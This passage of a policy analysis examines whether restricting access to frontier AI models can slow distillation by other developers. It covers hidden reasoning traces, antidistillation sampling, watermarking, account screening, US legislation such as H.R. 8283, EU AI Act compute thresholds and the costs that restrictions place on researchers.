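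Moonshot's stated aim was more modest: to avoid releasing open weights that would extend the limits of hacking ability. DeepSeek reports that its open V4.1-Flash scores 85.7% on the same test, so people can download a slightly better hacking model than Moonshot's.

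## Whether limiting access to earlier models can slow diffusion

Moonshot could filter its own model but could not control what DeepSeek released. American companies and officials have tried to intervene earlier by limiting followers' access to the models they learn from. They reason that if cheap training depends on earlier models, whoever controls those models can slow the followers down.

That conclusion needs two further assumptions. The first is that controls also cover substitute models, because a follower needs a suitable predecessor but rarely a particular one. The second is that a company selling access to its model can distinguish customers who are training a rival model from those doing ordinary work.

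### Making answers harder to learn from

The simplest defence is to hide the model's reasoning. Companies that offer reasoning models typically obscure the full trace, according to the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Ren and colleagues' student model learned very little when trained on its teacher's solutions without the traces. A summary of the reasoning presumably reveals more than the solution alone but less than the full trace.

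Hiding the trace also prevents honest customers from checking how the model reached its answer, and it protects some skills better than others. A model that works on a customer's code has to show the commands it runs and the files it changes, so a record of a long programming task reveals much of the method even without the private reasoning. In October, Anthropic added stronger isolation between models and a "preserved thinking" function that stops users from editing the conversation history, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

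A provider can also show the reasoning but alter it so that it teaches less. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to do this in *Antidistillation Sampling*. It uses a small *proxy* model to stand in for the unknown student:

1. Measure the proxy's loss on a set of problems, such as maths questions, and find the direction g in which a change to its parameters θ would raise that loss fastest.
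2. Make a second copy of the proxy, moved a small distance ε in that direction. This copy is slightly worse at maths.
3. At each token, compare the two copies. For every possible token v, compute Δ(v) = [log p(v | θ + εg) − log p(v | θ)] / ε.
4. Sample the teacher's next token with a probability proportional to q(v) × exp(λ × Δ(v)), where q(v) is the teacher's own probability.

A token with a positive Δ is one that the worse copy favours, so a student that learns to write it should become worse at maths. The strength λ sets how far the teacher's probabilities shift towards such tokens. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, with Δ at −0.5 and +0.5. With λ = 1, the probabilities become 0.36 and 0.64. If they had started at 0.99 and 0.01, they would become 0.97 and 0.03. The method therefore mostly changes which tokens the teacher writes where it was uncertain, so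 the teacher keeps much of its accuracy.

Antidistillation sampling alters a teacher model's reasoning traces so that a student model learns less from them. Savani and colleagues tested it with a 7-billion-parameter teacher, a 3-billion-parameter Llama student, and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen proxy used to estimate how a student would learn. The student learned less from the altered traces even though it and the proxy came from different model families. But raising λ, which controls the strength of the alteration, also lowers the teacher's own accuracy, so paying customers get worse answers too. The two passes through the proxy add about 12 billion FLOPs per token to the 14 billion that the teacher needs. For a teacher with 100 billion active parameters, the same proxy would add only 6%, though a proxy that small might not accurately predict how a large student would learn.

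Watermarks make it possible to trace a student model's training to a provider's output, though the student can still learn from that output. In a common design, the provider uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to split the vocabulary into two halves, then makes the tokens in one half, the "green" ones, slightly more probable. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. A student trained on this text picks up some of the same bias. If it writes 100,000 tokens and 51% are green instead of the expected 50%, the excess is 1,000 tokens, or 6.3 standard deviations, which would happen by chance less than once in a billion tests.

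*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) showed that a watermark can be detected in a fine-tuned model, with a p-value below 10⁻⁵, when as little as 5% of the training text carried it. Such a test would be better evidence that a student model was trained on another model's output than the student calling itself Claude. It can't prevent the spread, because the student already has the skill and its weights may already be public, so it is useful mainly if some penalty follows.

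### Telling a distiller from a customer

Account screening is meant to stop customers from collecting model outputs for distillation. CNAS divides the available signals into four kinds: the prompts, the customer's identity, the network a request comes from, and behaviour over time. None of these is conclusive, because honest customers also ask for synthetic data, have answers graded and send large batches of requests. The Frontier Model Forum lists the common methods of distillation and notes that each can serve a benign purpose.

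The volume per account is often modest too. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February averaged about 670 exchanges per fraudulent account, which a busy programmer could make in a few weeks. A provider that flags accounts more readily will catch more distillers, but also many lawful customers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 of a million accounts are distilling, and that a screening system catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags 950 distillers and 9,990 lawful customers, so about 91% of the flagged accounts are lawful. Toner told senators that many ways of clamping down would create barriers to normal commercial use.

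Each provider also sees only part of a distillation campaign. A follower may buy access to Claude from Anthropic and GPT from OpenAI, or to either through a cloud company. Amazon's cloud service promises customers that it won't share their prompts and answers with the companies that made the models. CNAS thinks this may prevent developers from noticing distillation there.

It would help if AI companies shared signals with each other, and the Frontier Model Forum has begun to organise this. But Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites an April Bloomberg report that the companies were sharing little because they were unsure what antitrust law lets competitors tell each other. The article predicts that narrow security sharing would survive a court challenge, but that cautious company lawyers will slow it down until the government confirms it is legal. The Justice Department and the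 Federal Trade Commission issued a statement of that kind for ordinary cybersecurity in 2014.

CNAS wants a similar statement for distillation that also covers the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what providers may disclose about customers. It proposes that members exchange hashes, which are short codes computed from suspicious prompts or account details. If two companies find the same hash, they know they have seen the same prompt or account detail, without either revealing a customer's text. CNAS also points out that xAI was not a member of the forum, so followers could have queried its models without the other companies knowing.

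### What the US government has done

On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. He committed the administration to share intelligence with American AI companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. Just Security notes that none of this yet imposes consequences on anyone. On 24 April, the State Department reportedly sent Beijing a formal message.

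Congress is considering a stronger measure. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed American model's capabilities to develop or improve another model. As introduced, the bill counts querying as an attack only if it gets around access controls, uses fraudulent credentials, or breaks terms that forbid training on the outputs. Because the definition includes any use that improves another model, it could cover grading and data cleaning as well as copying answers.

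The government would have 180 days to identify the attackers and the resellers who supply them with accounts. It would publish a list of attackers, and a committee would vote on adding them to the Entity List, a trade blacklist that bars those on it from receiving American technology without a licence. The president could also freeze their assets but wouldn't have to. Just Security considers this discretion an advantage because the president could offer to withdraw the threat when bargaining.

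The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the bill on 22 April. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimated that carrying it out would cost $35 million by 2031. Just Security reported that Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged Congress to pass it.

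A milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, followed in October. It would have the standards agency NIST write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among open models.

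The administration could blacklist companies without waiting for Congress, but it has been reluctant to. In June, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. According to Zhou, by mid-October the administration had not listed any developer of open-weight models over distillation.

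Listing a company would make it harder for the company to buy chips, but an American provider might still be free to answer its prompts. CNAS explains that the Commerce Department doesn't currently treat the sale of answers through an API as an export. To close this gap, CNAS proposes an emergency order that would let the government forbid such services. The government would first sanction the resellers and ban services to the Chinese developers, and would freeze the developers' assets only if they carried on. CNAS also supports the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cloud services and APIs.

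*AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, suggests using an existing law, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022. The act requires the government to impose at least five of twelve listed sanctions on foreigners who benefit from significant theft of trade secrets, and was first used in February 2026. But the government, and perhaps a court, would have to accept that the answers a company's model sells to the public add up to a trade secret, which IAPS concedes would be a novel reading of the law.

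### Access to models and access to chips

The case for these measures depends partly on existing US chip controls. IAPS argues that distillation partly gets around those controls, since the provider's chips generate the answers. But the follower still needs its own chips to train on the answers, and it needs more of them to train a more capable model. Chip controls therefore limit what a follower can do with the answers, and if it can't get them from the provider, it has to use some of its scarce chips to generate its own.

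In late 2026, advanced chips and the outputs of earlier models both became harder for Chinese developers to get. Since 19 November, a Commerce Department rule has imposed licence requirements meant to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in foreign data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) offers the first evidence that either restriction is causing delays. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November. One person familiar with the matter said it was delayed partly because safeguards against distillation were becoming more effective, and that the chip rule could push the release into 2027.

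Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing. Its newest model is on average half an interval old, so a one-year interval would add three months to its average lag behind the frontier, even if each model were as close to the frontier at release as before.

These accounts are anonymous, and companies that want the rules relaxed have reason to stress the damage. Z.ai also still released GLM-5.4 that same week, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company said a new design let it match models three or four times as large. Even so, the report about GLM-5.5 is direct but thin evidence that provider safeguards can delay a strong developer. It also suggests that losing chips would delay Chinese developers more than losing API access, which fits Lambert's view that most of the work is now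 in reinforcement learning.

### How the law counts an earlier model's compute

Governments that regulate models by training compute face a related problem, because a distilled model can be far more capable than the compute used in its own training would suggest. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its cumulative training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOPs. Recital 111 of the Act counts "pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning" towards the total. This includes the compute used to generate training data with a teacher model, but the recital doesn't mention the compute used to train the teacher.

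The difference is enormous. R1 uses 37 billion active parameters for each token, so writing the 4.3 billion tokens in its students' training set took about

2 × 37 billion × 4.3 billion = 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs

The true figure is higher because DeepSeek also generated answers that it discarded. Pretraining R1's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times as much.

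The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also cover when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result as a new model. As a rule of thumb, the modification has to use more than a third of the original model's training compute. Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5-32B on 18 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Training it for one pass over DeepSeek's examples takes 8.4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, and including the compute R1 used to write them brings the total to 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or about 0.03% of the original. That is about a thousandth of the threshold, yet the modification raised the model's AIME 2024 score from about 17% to 73%. A threshold that counted only the final training run would leave out the contributions of both R1 and the base model.

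Adding the teacher's whole training compute to every student's total would overstate the risk from small students. Epoch AI's speculative estimate is that GPT-5 took about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, which is above the Act's threshold for systemic risk. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned school maths from GPT-5 would then count as a systemic risk, as would every other student of GPT-5. Regulators can't work out how much of a teacher's ability reached a student by adding up compute, and testing the student is more direct. The Act allows for this, since the Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, including its benchmark results.

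### Public predecessors and the value of delay

The most serious objection to access control is that capable earlier models are already public. A developer shut out of Claude can still learn from Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose reasoning traces aren't hidden. The developer loses at most whatever advantage Claude has over Kimi as a teacher, which may be nothing for many skills.

Those who favour control reply that each new frontier model gives followers a new model to learn from. A model released today has abilities that no open-weight model has yet, and followers seem to value those abilities. CNAS notes that when Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Some of today's open models may also be strong partly because of access that providers are now trying to cut off. If so, controls would also slow the supply of open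 models that followers can learn from, and the delay would grow with each generation.

How long limiting access could delay followers depends on who else publishes weights. Even if every Chinese developer stopped releasing models, followers would still have Amazon's Ergo. It came out about six months behind the closed frontier, and American rules against foreign distillation don't affect it. So as long as someone with ample resources keeps publishing weights, limiting access can delay followers by months rather than years.

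Even a delay of a few months can be useful. Representative George Whitesides, a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, told Johnson that each month of delay gives another month to build safeguards. AISI and others estimate that open-weight models lag by four to seven months in hacking, so one extra month would give defenders 14 to 25% more time to use the better models to fix flaws. Defenders would benefit only if they used that time, and the delay would be less useful if it also slowed defenders in other countries.

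Limiting access can also backfire later, because it might leave Chinese companies less dependent on American models than before. A Fudan University researcher quoted by CNAS wrote that these companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts", and losing access would push them to do so. Whitesides's co-sponsor, Pat Harrigan, sees the danger in continued access instead. He fears that China is deliberately staying six to twelve months behind at 5 to 10% of the cost, and saving its money to overtake the United States later. The public evidence doesn't settle which of these would happen, but Harrigan's scenario requires Chinese companies to be holding back, and their scramble for foreign chips suggests that they aren't.

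Restrictions also burden people who have done nothing wrong. Academic researchers routinely train small models on the outputs of commercial ones, and Toner says the field largely accepts this as long as the researchers don't build a competing product. H.R. 8283 excludes training that a model's owner permits, but as introduced it lets a breach of the owner's terms count as an attack. Any foreign entity that carries out such an attack becomes an "entity of concern". That wording would cover a British university that trained a student model on Claude's answers to study hidden traits, against Anthropic's terms.

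The Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) sets out the criticism that terms of service are a poor basis for federal sanctions, because they are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time. It recommends requiring both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction before a name is added to the list, publishing a summary of the evidence for each name, and explicitly protecting open-source work and safety research. These changes would do little to weaken enforcement, since the large campaigns that Anthropic described would still qualify.

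Blacklisting and sanctions would also burden American businesses. According to Just Security, blacklisting would bring screening duties for cloud companies, and full sanctions would raise hard questions for firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. Just Security still favours using these powers, with licences and transition periods to limit the disruption.

Chinese officials make a broader objection, that distillation is standard practice. They are right about the technique, and OpenAI even sells tools for it, but the American complaint is about permission and false identities. The officials have a stronger point about consistency. As Johnson points out, American AI companies are themselves defending lawsuits from writers, artists and news organisations who say the companies trained on their work without permission or payment. A company that considers public text fair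 material for training will find it harder to explain why text from its own model is different. It can still object to fraud, which is another reason to base the law on fraud rather than terms of service.

### Where access control could bite

How much a follower would lose from limited access depends on what it uses the earlier model for. It would lose almost nothing if it used the model as a reference for selecting data, because a weak open model is often good enough and a text-only API doesn't return the loss values that the method needs.

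Filtering web text is nearly as hard to control, because open-weight models rate pages well enough and the classifiers from earlier projects are public. Limiting access would do more to hinder the cleaning of harder material. Z.ai presumably used Claude for this because Claude found errors that Z.ai's own models missed. Without Claude, more of those errors would stay in the training data, at least until an open model could find them.

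Access control is most useful against distillation, and only for abilities that no open model has yet. Hiding reasoning traces helps protect a model's reasoning ability from being copied, and screening makes large-scale collection of outputs slower and more expensive. A provider can prevent on-policy distillation by not selling its model's probabilities for text that customers supply. These measures hardly matter for the small teams that depend most on a teacher, because an open-weight model is already a better teacher than their student models can make full use of.

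Grading is the hardest use to protect by changing the output, because the verdict is what the customer pays for. A provider can't hide it, a single "pass" or "fail" is too short to carry a watermark, and deliberately giving wrong verdicts would cheat honest customers. The remaining option is screening, which is helped by the number of verdicts that training requires. A reinforcement learning run of 1,000 steps, with 512 questions per step and 16 answers to each, would need 8.2 million verdicts, enough to stand out if they came from one customer. A follower can avoid most of these requests where a rule or an open model can do the grading, so screening would matter mainly for long, open-ended tasks that only the best models can judge.

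None of these controls affects the downloaded base model, which usually saves a small developer more than all other uses of earlier models combined. NSTM-4 and H.R. 8283 are about closed models, and Zhou describes American policy as avoiding a general ban on Chinese open-weight ones. Even a ban would stop people from using the weights only where the government could enforce it. The supply of new base models depends on whether Alibaba, Moonshot, Amazon and others keep publishing them.
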